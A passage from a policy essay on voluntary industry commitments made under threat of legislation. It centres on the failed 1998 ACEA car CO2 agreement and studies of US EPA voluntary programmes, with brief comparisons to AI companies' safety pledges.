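On 18 February 1998 the Commission showed the car-makers its ideas for a directive at a workshop in Strasbourg. The ideas included financial penalties and sales bans for models that used too much fuel, with separate standards for each class of car. Porsche said that such measures would destroy it. The makers of small cars also disliked the proposal, because a standard for their class alone could be stricter than one for the whole market. Officials made clear that they would not accept an offer above 140 g/km. A Renault note after the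 meeting recorded that Parliament's involvement "makes it uncontrollable". On 10 March ACEA offered 140 g/km.

Within a year, ACEA had raised its offer from a 9.5% cut by 2005 to a 25% cut by 2008. Milor concludes that the companies "voluntarily" accepted the agreement as a lesser evil than a directive, on terms that the Commission largely dictated. This corrects the common view that the car lobby manoeuvred the Commission into a soft deal. It is also strong evidence that the threat of legislation can make firms promise more, because the notes date from the weeks when the firms changed their minds.

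It is less clear that the threat was credible. Coss (1998) reported in May that Bjerregaard would find it hard to get a deal through the Council of Ministers against the car-makers' wishes, because their lobby was powerful in many member states. PSA's lobbyists knew that the environment department was having trouble drafting a directive. The industry department did not want a directive, because it would have given the environment department and Parliament control over a policy the industry department wanted to keep. It nevertheless used Parliament's 90 g/km figure to frighten the companies. In Halfteck's terms, the firms were reacting less to the sincerity of the officials they were dealing with than to what Parliament might do if those officials lost control.

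Opel, General Motors' German subsidiary, told ACEA in February that GM preferred an agreement to legislation, but warned against promising a very low figure that was unfeasible or extremely expensive. At least one car-maker saw a problem with making a promise it couldn't keep, unlike the firm in Glachant's model, which will sign any agreement.

Japanese and Korean manufacturers had even less choice. They wanted a 25% cut in CO2 emissions, which would have been easier for them than 140 g/km. The Commission told them to commit voluntarily to 140 g/km or face a directive, and they agreed to meet that target in 2009, a year after the European manufacturers were due to meet it.

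### What the car-makers signed

The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) includes the full text of ACEA's commitment. These were the main terms:

- The average new car that ACEA's members sold in the EU would emit 140 g/km by 2008, mainly through better technology.
- For 2003, ACEA considered a range of 165 to 170 g/km appropriate, but added that this was not "a commitment of any sort".
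- Some members would sell models emitting 120 g/km or less by 2000, and in 2003 ACEA would review whether the industry could move towards an average of 120 by 2012.
- ACEA and the Commission would monitor progress jointly, and official reports would not mention individual companies' results.
- ACEA assumed that good enough fuel would be available, that foreign rivals would make equivalent efforts, and that nothing would hamper the spread of direct-injection petrol and diesel engines.

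The target applied to the industry as a whole, and the companies did not agree on how much each would contribute. The Commission's competition department had said that such an agreement, called burden-sharing, was illegal, and many outsiders assumed that the companies had secretly made one. Milor found that they had not. The makers of small cars refused to go below 140 to compensate for the Germans' large cars, and everyone needed a deal quickly, so they did not settle the division. A year later PSA objected when an ACEA document listed progress by company, because this might lead to monitoring of each manufacturer.

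The Commission made a written threat for each stage of the bargain. The threat for the signing stage came on 29 June 1998, when the Commission declared, at Parliament's invitation, that if the talks with ACEA failed it "undertakes to consider the introduction of binding legislation". ACEA had already offered 140 g/km and most of the other terms by then, so the declaration cannot explain the target. The Strasbourg workshop is a much more likely explanation.

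The European Commission's threat for the delivery stage is in its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the formal response to ACEA. In a recital, one of the introductory clauses that give the reasons for a legal act, the Commission wrote that it "intends to present a legislative proposal on CO2 emissions from passenger cars" if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress, measured in particular against the range for 2003. The threat did not apply if the Commission was satisfied that the failure was due to "factors for which ACEA cannot be held accountable".

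"Intends to present" is firmer than "undertakes to consider", and none of the AI promises of 2023 and 2024 included a similar clause. ACEA had written that it assumed its commitments were a complete substitute for new regulation, as long as it honoured them. On paper, the Commission had made a conditional threat of the kind Halfteck describes, with a number, a date and a stated consequence. However, it could promise only a proposal, which Parliament and the Council of Ministers would still have to pass.

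### How the target slipped

Getting from 186 g/km in 1995 to 140 in 2008 required a cut of about 2.2% a year. By 2007 ACEA's average was 157, a cut of about 1.4% a year. The average for all makers was slightly higher, at about 158. To keep its promise, ACEA would have had to cut its average by almost 11% in the remaining year.

The yearly results come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010), and the figure for 1998 from Milor. The pace changed a good deal over the period:

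| Period | ACEA average, g/km | Cut per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 1998, before the agreement | 186 to 178 | 1.5% |
| 1998 to 2000 | 178 to 169 | 2.5% |
| 2000 to 2004 | 169 to 161 | 1.3% |
| 2004 to 2006 | 160.7 to 159.7 | 0.3% |
| 2006 to 2007 | 160 to 157 | 1.7% |
| 2007 to 2009 | 157 to 145 | 3.9% |

ACEA had said that progress would be slow at first and faster later, because new engines and cleaner fuels would take time to arrive. The 2003 range therefore required cuts of only 1.1% to 1.5% a year from 1995, which would have left cuts of 3.2% to 3.8% a year between 2003 and 2008. Instead, the car-makers were inside the range by 2000, three years early, and then their progress almost stopped.

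This mattered for the threat of legislation because the 2003 range was the only checkpoint before the deadline. ACEA's average was 162.5 g/km in 2003, better than the range required, so the Commission had no obvious grounds to act under its own recital. But the industry then needed to cut emissions by 2.9% a year to reach 140, and over the next three years it cut them by 0.6% a year. A steady path from 186 to 140 would have put the 2003 target at about 156.

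The Korean car-makers' record suggests that a demanding checkpoint might have helped. DieselNet's *EU*, a summary of the agreements, gives their interim target range for 2004 as 165 to 170. They were at 179 in 2003 and fell by over 6% to 167.5 the next year, just in time to meet the target. This is only weak evidence, because a change in the mix of models could also have caused a drop that large.

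### Warnings, objections and a law

The Commission began to warn the car-makers openly in 2006. DW's *EU Warns Carmakers Over Exhaust Emissions* (2006) reported in September that Günter Verheugen, the commissioner for industry, had called the situation unsatisfactory. His spokesman said the Commission would not hesitate to exchange the carrot for the stick, but he gave no date. ACEA replied that it was too early to tell whether the industry would reach the target, so talk of legislation was inappropriate. It added that 30% of new cars were below the target average, compared with 2.6% a decade earlier. In October the Commission said it would propose a law in 2007 if necessary.

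In February 2007, without waiting for the 2008 results, the European Commission concluded in *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) that the voluntary agreement had not succeeded and that the Commission would turn to legislation. It planned to propose a binding average of 130 g/km for 2012. Better tyres, air conditioning and biofuels were to provide the further cut of 10 g/km needed to reach the old goal of 120.

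The industry also warned that car-makers might move production out of the EU to cut labour costs while meeting the new standards. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2007) answered that manufacturers from Japan, Korea and the United States would have to meet the same standards for cars they sold in Europe, and already faced strict fuel-efficiency policies at home. Parliament and the Council of Ministers agreed on a text in December 2008 and adopted it in April 2009.

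The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) kept the agreement's way of measuring emissions but made each manufacturer responsible for meeting its own target. Makers of heavier cars got higher targets, and the targets were set so that the average across all makers would be 130 g/km. Manufacturers could pool their results, and small ones could apply for easier targets. The Commission had to publish every company's result each year, which the 1998 agreement had ruled out.

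Until 2018, a manufacturer that missed its target paid €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. ACEA missed its 2008 target by 12.3 grams. At those rates, a company that missed by the same amount would have paid about €930 for every car it sold, but under the agreement the companies paid nothing.

The legislators also gave the industry more time. The target covered 65% of each company's new cars in 2012 and did not cover all of them until 2015. In exchange, the legislators added a target of 95 g/km for 2020.

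### Did the law speed things up?

Emissions fell much faster once the law was coming. ACEA's average dropped 3.0% in 2008 and 4.7% in 2009. The average for all makers fell from 145.7 g/km in 2009 to 126.6 in 2013, about 3.5% a year, compared with 1.2% a year between 2000 and 2007. The first fines applied to cars sold in 2012, so the companies had started to respond several years before they had to.

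However, several other things changed at the same time. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributed the wave of fuel-saving models in 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new CO2-based car taxes. By 2010 more than half of member states had linked their car taxes to CO2.

The recession then moved buyers towards smaller and cheaper cars. It was probably a minor factor in 2008, when car sales in the older member states were less than 7% below their ten-year average. It mattered more in 2009, when several governments also paid people to scrap old cars and buy new ones. The European Commission accepted that the crisis explained part of that year's fall in new-car CO2 emissions.

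But the recession cannot explain why emissions kept falling quickly until 2013, and oil prices explain only part of the fall. Petrol prices in the older member states rose by 74% between 1995 and 2005, yet progress was slowing at the end of that period. Transport & Environment (2010) found that all 14 major manufacturers cut emissions in 2009, which fits a law that applied to each of them, though the recession also affected them all.

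A more serious problem is that some of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. Kollamthodi (2015), in *Evaluation of Regulations 443/2009 and 510/2011 on the reduction of CO2 emissions*, a review for the Commission, found a growing gap between test results and emissions on the road. The Commission had forecast that the average buyer would save €3,179 on fuel over a car's lifetime. Kollamthodi put the actual saving at €1,330 for petrol cars and €976 for diesels, and attributed the shortfall to this gap. Because fines depended on the laboratory figure, the law gave companies a stronger reason to improve that figure by whatever means the test allowed. Emissions on the road therefore fell more slowly after 2007 than the table shows.

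Kollamthodi credited the regulation with more than 65% of the cut in car emissions, the voluntary agreement with 22%, improvements that would have happened anyway with 11%, and growth in diesel sales with 2%. He said taxes, fuel prices and changes in car size could also have played a role but gave them no share, so his figure for the regulation is best read as an upper estimate.

The law also cost much less than expected. Manufacturers spent about €17 billion between 2007 and 2013, or about €183 per car, against forecasts of €36 billion to €81 billion. According to a study ACEA commissioned in 1998, an average of 120 g/km would threaten 700,000 jobs and end the market for large cars. If the companies believed anything close to that, they overestimated how severe the threatened law would be, which would help explain why they promised as much as they did.

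### Why the promise failed

The most obvious explanation is that the threat was too far in the future. In 1998 the Commission had committed itself to act only after a failure, and the first fines came 14 years after the promise. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a euro of compliance costs in 2012 would have been worth about 26 cents to a company in 1998. In Glachant's model, this delay makes signing attractive.

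A PSA note from February 1999 complicates the explanation. Its author expected the Commission to propose a law immediately if ACEA failed, and wrote that the texts were ready and the procedure would be exceptionally quick. Environmental groups said at the time that the Commission had prepared no such proposal. Even if they were right, the firms' conduct depended on what the firms believed. But the author expected this response only if ACEA failed through "ill will or bad faith". If other companies read the escape clause in the same way, they would have seen little risk of legislation from an honest shortfall.

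The EU also showed car-makers that a voluntary agreement might not keep a law away for long. ACEA had signed a similar agreement on pedestrian safety in 2001, and the EU replaced it with a directive in 2003. Yet the car-makers' progress on CO2 over the next three years was the slowest of the whole period.

The lack of liability for individual firms is a second possible cause. If a company with a tenth of ACEA's sales cut its own average by 10 grams per kilometre, the industry's average fell by 1 gram. The company bore the whole cost, and nobody outside could see what it had done, since official reports gave only totals. This is close to a textbook case of free riding. But the Japanese and Korean associations had the same kind of collective target and came much closer to it, although they had started from a higher level. In 2009 they averaged 142.6 and 141.8 grams, against ACEA's 145.1. The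 Koreans had only four companies to coordinate, and the Japanese also faced fuel-economy rules at home. Collective liability probably did more damage in a large, divided association than it would have in a small one.

Consumer demand is the third explanation, and the one that suits the industry best. Between 1995 and 2004 the average car from an ACEA member became 15% heavier and 28% more powerful, which offset part of the improvement in engines. Buyers wanted larger cars with air conditioning, and a study for the Commission found that fuel economy was not generally a major factor in their decisions. But companies also shape demand. Surveys in Britain and Germany found that the cars in advertisements emitted far more CO2 on average than the cars people bought.

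ACEA had also accepted this risk in writing. It had assumed it could reach 140 without new taxes to steer buyers, and the Commission was relying on taxes and labels to get from 140 to 120. Governments handled the taxes poorly, which explains why the EU missed 120 but does not excuse the car-makers for missing 140.

The timing favours the distant threat of legislation over the other two explanations. CO2 reductions were fastest just after signing, slowest in 2005 and 2006, and fast again once the Commission had announced a law. Neither the collective target nor the growing weight and power of cars can easily account for this pattern, since the target was collective throughout the agreement and cars grew heavier and more powerful over most of it. The fast early reductions may owe something to new direct-injection diesel engines, which ACEA was counting on anyway. Even so, the pattern is what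 one would expect if the car-makers' effort depended on how close the law seemed.

### A failed threat or a late one?

On the stricter view, the threat failed because the EU had to pass the law in the end. The agreement may even have achieved nothing. If emissions had kept falling at the pace of 1995 to 1998, the average in 2007 would have been about 156 g/km, slightly better than the actual 157. But three years is a short baseline, and the national pledges may already have sped up the decline in those years. The agreement looks better against the Commission's 1997 judgement that business as usual would, at best, bring the average to about 169 in 2005, when ACEA reached 160. The agreement therefore probably cut emissions by between 0 and 9 g/km by the mid-2000s, out of the 46 that ACEA had promised.

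The agreement may also have done harm by taking the place of a law. Transport & Environment's *Mandatory limits reduce prices* blamed it for keeping binding standards away. The average new car reached 140 g/km in 2010, two years late. But a directive might not have passed in 1998, given the strength of the car lobby in the Council of Ministers, and it might have been weak if it had.

The case for calling the threat late is that the Commission then carried it out almost exactly as the recital had described, and did so before the deadline had passed. Regulating was also easier than it would have been in 1998, because the regulation built on a monitoring system that the EU had set up in 2000 to follow the agreement, and the industry could hardly argue that voluntary action was enough. Transport & Environment, which had criticised the agreement for years, considered its failure the inspiration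 for the binding targets.

The companies had little reason to regret signing, however. They avoided a directive that might have included sales bans and Parliament's 90 g/km limit. They then missed the target without paying anything, and the law that followed did not fully apply its 130 g/km limit until 2015. Missing the target seems to have cost them less than meeting it would have.

The failure made officials less willing to trust further promises from the industry. Milor writes that environmental groups, Parliament and the Commission no longer expect it to meet demanding targets voluntarily. When the Commission turned to vans in October 2009, it proposed a binding regulation closely modelled on the one for cars.

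## Other industries: threats that worked, were not needed, or backfired

The car-makers cut CO2 fastest when a law seemed close, but that is one promise by one industry. Companies in other industries have made promises under strong threats, weak threats and no threat. Political scientists have studied several of these promises through interviews and documents. Economists have mostly studied American factories, comparing companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that stayed out. The two groups' findings conflict in places, partly because the economists' usual comparison cannot detect the effect of a threat that every company faces.

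### Recycling plastic and paper

Héritier and Eckert compared six cases in the plastics and paper industries and drew on 46 interviews.

European makers of PVC, the plastic in many window frames, pipes and floors, signed a voluntary commitment under a strong threat of legislation. Campaigners wanted governments to restrict the material, and in 2000 the European Commission published a consultation paper that discussed binding measures. The makers pledged to recycle 200,000 tonnes of PVC waste a year by 2010. The Commission never proposed a law, and the threat faded. The makers recycled 38,800 tonnes in 2005, about a fifth of the target, and 83,000 tonnes in 2006.

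The paper industry had much less to fear from legislation, yet it met its target of recycling 56% of paper. Héritier and Eckert attribute this to money, since paper mills buy waste paper as a raw material and collecting it is profitable. Old PVC, by contrast, comes out of demolished buildings with metal and rubber attached, and it competes with new plastic that is often cheaper.

The PVC makers' record is better than the 2005 figure suggests, because their target was not due until 2010 and the industry reported that year that it had passed it. Collection networks take time to build, so a slow start need not mean bad faith. The car-makers had also expected to do most of their work late, but they never sped up as planned. The PVC case is good evidence that a threat can get an industry to sign a commitment, but only moderate evidence that the industry delivers less when the threat fades.

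British PVC makers made a pledge without a threat of legislation. This counts against the view that a threat is necessary, and it fits Börzel's view that market incentives or pressure from outside government can take its place.

If Héritier and Eckert are right about financial incentives, some of the AI promises need no threat. A company already has reason to protect its unreleased model weights, because they are its most valuable property. Letting outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities before launch takes time and may produce bad news, so that promise is much more like PVC recycling than paper recycling.

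### A threat that brought in the opponents

The European Commission made a threat in 2003 that seems to have wrecked the agreement it was meant to help. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) reconstructs the case from documents and 18 interviews.

The standard international shipping container fits European pallets badly. It holds at most 25 of them, and a crane lift costs the same whether the box is full or not. Hauliers, railways and barge operators had therefore developed their own boxes, most of which did not fit one another's equipment. In the mid-1990s, companies that specialised in moving freight between road and rail began writing a common standard in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had preliminarily agreed on a stackable box that would hold up to 33 pallets and that cranes could lift from the top. Consultants later estimated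 that it could cut logistics costs by an average of 2% on journeys of 400 kilometres or more.

In April 2003 the Commission proposed to recognise the design as an official European standard. Companies could have gone on using other boxes, but the Commission gave the impression that further legislation would reward those who used the new box or penalise those who didn't, and it refused to explain what it had in mind. Rumours spread of tax breaks, subsidies reserved for users of the standard, and a ban on other boxes after a few years. The industry believed the threat because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing laws.

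While the standard was optional, companies that disliked it could ignore the committee and not buy the box. Once it might become compulsory, they had a reason to take part and try to change or stop it. Barge operators pointed out that the new box was wider, which meant many barges would carry three abreast instead of four and lose a quarter of their capacity. A deep-sea shipping company argued that thin-walled containers could fit both European pallets and the cells of container ships. The committee's consensus collapsed, and CEN never called a vote.

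Legislation also gave the opponents more places to block the standard. Hauliers and deep-sea shippers persuaded the Council of Ministers to drop the proposal after one round of discussion. The European Parliament voted to make the box narrower, so that it would fit container ships but no longer hold pallets properly. The Commission restored the width in 2004, but after a reshuffle the officials who favoured the standard lost influence in their department. The companies that had paid for the technical work also lost interest. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008.

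Meyer concludes that a threat of intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation to succeed. He argues that companies often reach agreement because only a small, like-minded group takes part, and that a threat brings in everyone else by raising the stakes.

That mechanism is convincing, but two features of the case limit how far it applies. The design was already six years old when the Commission intervened, and the industry had not adopted it, so the threat may have ended an effort that was already failing. The threat also differed from the one in the formal models, where every firm dislikes the law and will give something up to avoid it. Here the law would have imposed one group's design on its rivals, so the companies that wrote the standard stood to gain from the law.

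A government would run the same risk if it threatened to make one AI company's safety framework compulsory for all. The Seoul commitments avoided the problem by letting each company set its own thresholds. This left the companies little to fight over, but it made the commitments less demanding.

### Privacy notices and a law that never came

In the late 1990s, American websites collected personal data with almost no legal limits. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could act against a site that broke its own privacy policy, but it generally could not require a site to have one. In June 1998, it reported to Congress that of about 1,400 sites surveyed, more than 85% collected personal information and only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it.

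That July, the agency's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that it should consider a law unless the industry had effective self-regulation by the end of the year. Companies formed the Online Privacy Alliance to promote common guidelines, and certification schemes such as TRUSTe and BBBOnline sold or planned seals for websites that met their standards. By 1999 about two-thirds of sites posted some kind of privacy notice, and the agency told Congress that a law was not yet appropriate.

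In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission changed its mind and voted three to two to ask Congress for online privacy legislation. A new survey had found that 88% of a random sample of websites posted some privacy information, but only 20% met all four of the agency's standards even in part: telling people what the site collected, giving them choices about its use, letting them see their own data, and keeping that data secure. Only 8% carried a privacy seal.

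Congress did not pass a general law on online privacy. President Bush appointed Timothy Muris to succeed Pitofsky, and in October 2001 Muris announced that the agency would not seek new legislation. He promised instead to increase spending on enforcing existing privacy rules by 50 percent. In Halfteck's terms, the threat under Pitofsky met the credibility condition fairly well, since the agency did go to Congress as it had said it would. The threat probably never met the effectiveness condition, because an agency can only recommend a law.

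In a 2011 history for the World Privacy Forum, privacy specialists Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon found a pattern of industry privacy schemes that companies launched under pressure from regulators and let decline once the pressure eased. A group of data brokers that had adopted privacy principles in 1997 disbanded in 2001. An association of online advertising networks, whose code the Federal Trade Commission had praised in 2000, shrank to two members.

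The World Privacy Forum campaigns for privacy laws, so it had reason to stress the failures. The timing also has other explanations. The dot-com crash bankrupted many internet advertisers in 2000 and 2001, and after the attacks of September 2001 politicians cared more about expanding surveillance than limiting it. Still, the data brokers dropped their scheme even though they had not gone bankrupt.

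Privacy policies outlasted the seals and associations. They were easy to post, and the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for deceiving customers if it broke its posted policy. The threat of legislation thus produced a lasting change in what websites disclosed, but even at its strongest it led few sites to do harder things, such as letting users see their data. Counting published policies in 2000 would have made self-regulation look nearly complete.

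### Did joining the 33/50 programme cut pollution?

Economists have tried to measure the effects of promises like these, and the programme they have studied most is 33/50, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. The EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Nobody could enforce the pledges, but a separate law already required factories to report their toxic releases every year, so researchers could compare the releases of members and non-members.

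Between 1990 and 1996, members of the programme cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59% and non-members by 43%, while releases of other reported toxic chemicals fell by about 25%. Some of the fall in the 17 chemicals would have happened without the programme. An international treaty was phasing out two of them because they damage the ozone layer, and Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require limits on toxic air pollution, so companies had binding rules to prepare for whether they joined or not. The target was also easier than it looked, because companies could count cuts they had made since 1988, before the programme existed.

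The remaining problem is selection. A factory may already plan to replace a solvent because a cheaper one has come on the market. Joining the programme costs it nothing and earns it some public praise, and its emissions will fall as already planned. If many members are like this, members will outperform non-members even if the programme changes nothing.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the American chemical industry. After correcting statistically for which companies chose to join, they found that membership led to a significant fall in toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. Companies joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid the future costs of liability and binding rules. Membership reduced their current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. The reduced return suggests that at least some companies did more than sign.

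*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) estimates that the programme cut members' releases by over 45% of their 1990 level, using data on 319 manufacturers between 1989 and 1995. It puts the reduction that Khanna and Damon attributed to the programme at under 19%. Innes and Sam first estimated how likely each company was to join, given its size, industry, past inspections and other traits. They then compared releases over time, adding a term for unobserved traits that might make a company more likely both to join and to cut its releases.

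Innes and Sam's figure is probably too high. They measured releases in pounds, weighted by toxicity, and allowed for a yearly trend that changes every company's releases by the same amount. But the average member released nearly eight times as much as the average non-member in 1990. If every company had cut its releases by a third for reasons unrelated to the programme, members would have shown a far bigger drop in pounds, and much of the difference could have shown up in the estimate as an effect of the programme. The percentage gap in their data is smaller. Members cut releases by 50% on average between 1991 and 1995, and non-members by 34%.

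Other researchers found even less. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), returning to a question they had studied in 2007, found little evidence that members cut more than non-members. In the 2007 study, the effect vanished once they allowed for changes over time that affected all companies. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016), a review of the American research, attributes this mainly to the credit for earlier cuts. It also cites a 2006 study that found no benefit from membership in most industries.

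Innes and Sam's data rule out one cynical explanation, that members had nearly reached the target before they joined. Future members cut releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, while other companies cut theirs by 35.5%. Members may still have had easier cuts left to make. Between 70% and 85% of the programme's estimated effect came in 1992, its first full year, as one would expect if companies joined with a project already under way. The car-makers also did some of their best work just after signing.

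Companies that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. The most useful result for the theory is Innes and Sam's estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections of a company's factories by 26% to 37%, depending on the method, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. The EPA had said that membership would bring no relief from normal enforcement. Either its staff and state inspectors were quietly rewarding members, or they were spending their time on companies they trusted less.

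This incentive differs from a legislative threat because the companies already faced binding rules and wanted less attention from the regulators who enforced them. They could offer that reward immediately, to one company at a time, without a vote by legislators. It also avoided free riding, because a company that stayed out got no benefit from its competitors' membership. A government can use this incentive only in an industry it already inspects, and in 2023 no American agency inspected AI models for dangerous abilities.

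### Measuring the threat itself

Few researchers have estimated the effect of the fear of a law separately, because it is harder to observe than membership of a programme. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that companies reduced toxic releases more where membership was higher, which fits a model of firms acting early to keep campaigners from organising. Enforcement could explain part of this result, since Innes and Sam found that factories in states with more Sierra Club members faced more enforcement actions.

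*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) studies the Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary scheme for metal finishers, the mostly small firms that plate and coat metal parts. The EPA launched it after proposing new limits in 1995 on waste water from factories that make or treat metal products, and before proposing stricter ones in 2001. Members promised, among other things, that by 2002 they would halve both their water use and the metal they released to air and water. People who took part in the negotiations mentioned the proposed rule as one reason they agreed.

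Brouhle and colleagues followed 199 plants, 65 of them members, from 1995 to 2003. Membership made no significant difference to air emissions over the whole period. Members did worse than non-members at first but better later, around the time the EPA toughened its proposal. Plants that shifted away from the chemicals covered by the proposed rule cut their total emissions significantly, whether or not they were members, which Brouhle and colleagues interpret as a response to the threat.

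Their measure of the threat is the change in the share of a plant's emissions that the rule would cover, but that share can change for reasons unrelated to the rule. Suppose a plant emits 100 pounds of a covered solvent and 100 pounds of other chemicals. If it stops using the solvent, its total emissions fall by half and its covered share falls from half to nothing. Because the equation relates these two changes, it would count the fall in emissions as a response to the rule, even if the plant stopped only because the solvent had become expensive.

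The effect is also fairly small. The covered share fell by about 3 percentage points at the average plant, which is associated with total emissions an estimated 9% lower. Average emissions across the sample nearly halved over the same years, so most of the reduction must have come from something else.

In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule because it had calculated that half of the independent metal-finishing shops would close if they had to comply. A very severe threat may therefore not be credible. If the firms had understood this earlier, they would have had much less reason to volunteer anything.

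A similar pattern appeared in Ohio, which ranked among the most polluted states in the US by reported toxic releases. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited the 100 biggest emitters to join a voluntary programme called Tox-Minus. Forty-four accepted, and nine factories that had not been invited also joined. Griffiths and colleagues compared emissions before and after the programme began, matching members with similar non-members. They found that invited factories cut their air emissions significantly, whether or not they joined.

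The invitation may have worked as a threat. The letters contained no hint of a law, but a company might have reasoned that a state embarrassed by its ranking would impose cuts if it could not get them voluntarily. Halfteck calls this an anticipatory threat. The cuts may also have had other causes. Companies that top a list one year tend to fall back afterwards, because an unusually bad year put some of them there. The recession of 2008 and 2009 also hit Ohio's heavy industry hard, and the biggest factories may have cut production the most.

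### Promises without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without a government asking for it. The American industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans who viewed the industry unfavourably rose from 40% to 58%, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careless company could therefore damage them all, and this shared harm invites free riding (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*).

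The association's roughly 180 member companies all had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have and which specialists they should employ, but not how much pollution they should cut. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, so a company could comply by, for example, using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone when King and Lenox wrote. American competition law also limits how far rivals may punish one another.

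King and Lenox set out two competing predictions. Many economists expected companies to join for the reputation and do little. Some sociologists expected shame, shared norms and the exchange of good practice to raise standards without penalties, and the association held thousands of meetings a year where this could happen. After comparing members with non-members, King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Griffiths and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that members improved no more than other companies and may have done worse. A 2015 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Michael Delgado reached the same conclusion.

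A company that was improving slowly had more to gain from a respectable label, so the programme may have attracted poor performers without making any company's performance worse. The industry as a whole did become cleaner over these years. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production. The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. According to King's later account in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, successful schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and many use third parties to check compliance.

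After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. The institute cannot close a plant, but it can report its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which can. King and Lenox report that it has done so twice, and that in one of those cases the commission ordered a plant to shut down. Chemical companies in Responsible Care faced no equivalent threat.

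Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when individual factories keep promises of this kind. They studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had reported their own violations to the EPA and promised to police themselves in return for lower penalties. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Those with poor compliance records, where regulators most needed self-policing to work, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

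They also found that facilities followed through more often when they had committed themselves without an explicit threat of penalties. This seems to contradict the idea of the shadow of hierarchy. A threat may crowd out good intentions, so that managers do the minimum once they feel coerced. But selection can also explain the result. A factory that volunteers unprompted probably has managers who care about compliance, while a threat also brings in factories that would never have come forward. Those factories may keep their promises less often than the volunteers and still behave better than they would have without the threat.

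### Comparing what the two kinds of research can detect

Griffiths and colleagues' review covers a range of American programmes, and adding the likelihood of binding rules at the time gives a rough comparison.

| Programme | Binding rules in prospect | Did members do better than non-members? |
|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (toxic chemicals) | Yes, under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 | Disputed, from no difference to a cut of over 45% |
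| Strategic Goals Program (metal finishing) | Yes, proposed in 1995 and 2001 | Not overall, but yes in the later years |
| Climate Wise (companies' energy use) | Little prospect | Yes, but only for one or two years |
| Climate Challenge (electricity companies) | Little prospect | No, possibly worse |
| Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Registry | Little prospect | No, members' emissions rose while others' fell |
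| Responsible Care (chemicals) | No specific rule | No, possibly worse |

Members did best where a rule was coming, as the theory predicts. But six programmes are too few to prove the theory, and they also differ in many other ways. Toxic chemicals, for instance, are often easier to replace than fossil fuels.

Comparing members with non-members has a deeper flaw as a test of threats, because a proposed law would apply to both groups. If fear of the law makes both cut pollution by a fifth, the comparison shows no difference between them. An economist could correctly conclude that the programme failed, but would learn nothing about the effect of the threat. Metal finishing may be an example, since Brouhle and colleagues found that members and non-members responded to the proposed rule in the same way. Studies that find no benefit from joining are therefore weaker evidence against the shadow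 of hierarchy than they first appear.

Case study researchers can follow a threat as it rises and fades, and sometimes read what managers wrote at the time, as Milor did with the car-makers. But they can't observe the same industry without the threat. They also tend to choose industries known for their voluntary agreements, which leaves out those where officials made a threat and nothing happened. Interviews add another bias, because managers may prefer to say they acted from conviction, and officials may prefer to say their threat worked.

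Some of the disagreement is about substance. The privacy schemes suggest that companies do less once a threat fades, while Short and Toffel found that companies were best at keeping promises they had made without any threat. In Meyer's case a believable threat destroyed an agreement, though standard economic models predict it would help. Segerson, who discusses both the advantages and disadvantages of threats, cites several scholars, including Khanna and Damon, who argue that voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong regulatory threat. On the evidence here, those scholars are probably right about getting companies to sign. For getting companies to keep their promises, the evidence favors regular inspection over the threat of a new law, and companies have the least incentive to cheat where the promised conduct is already profitable.

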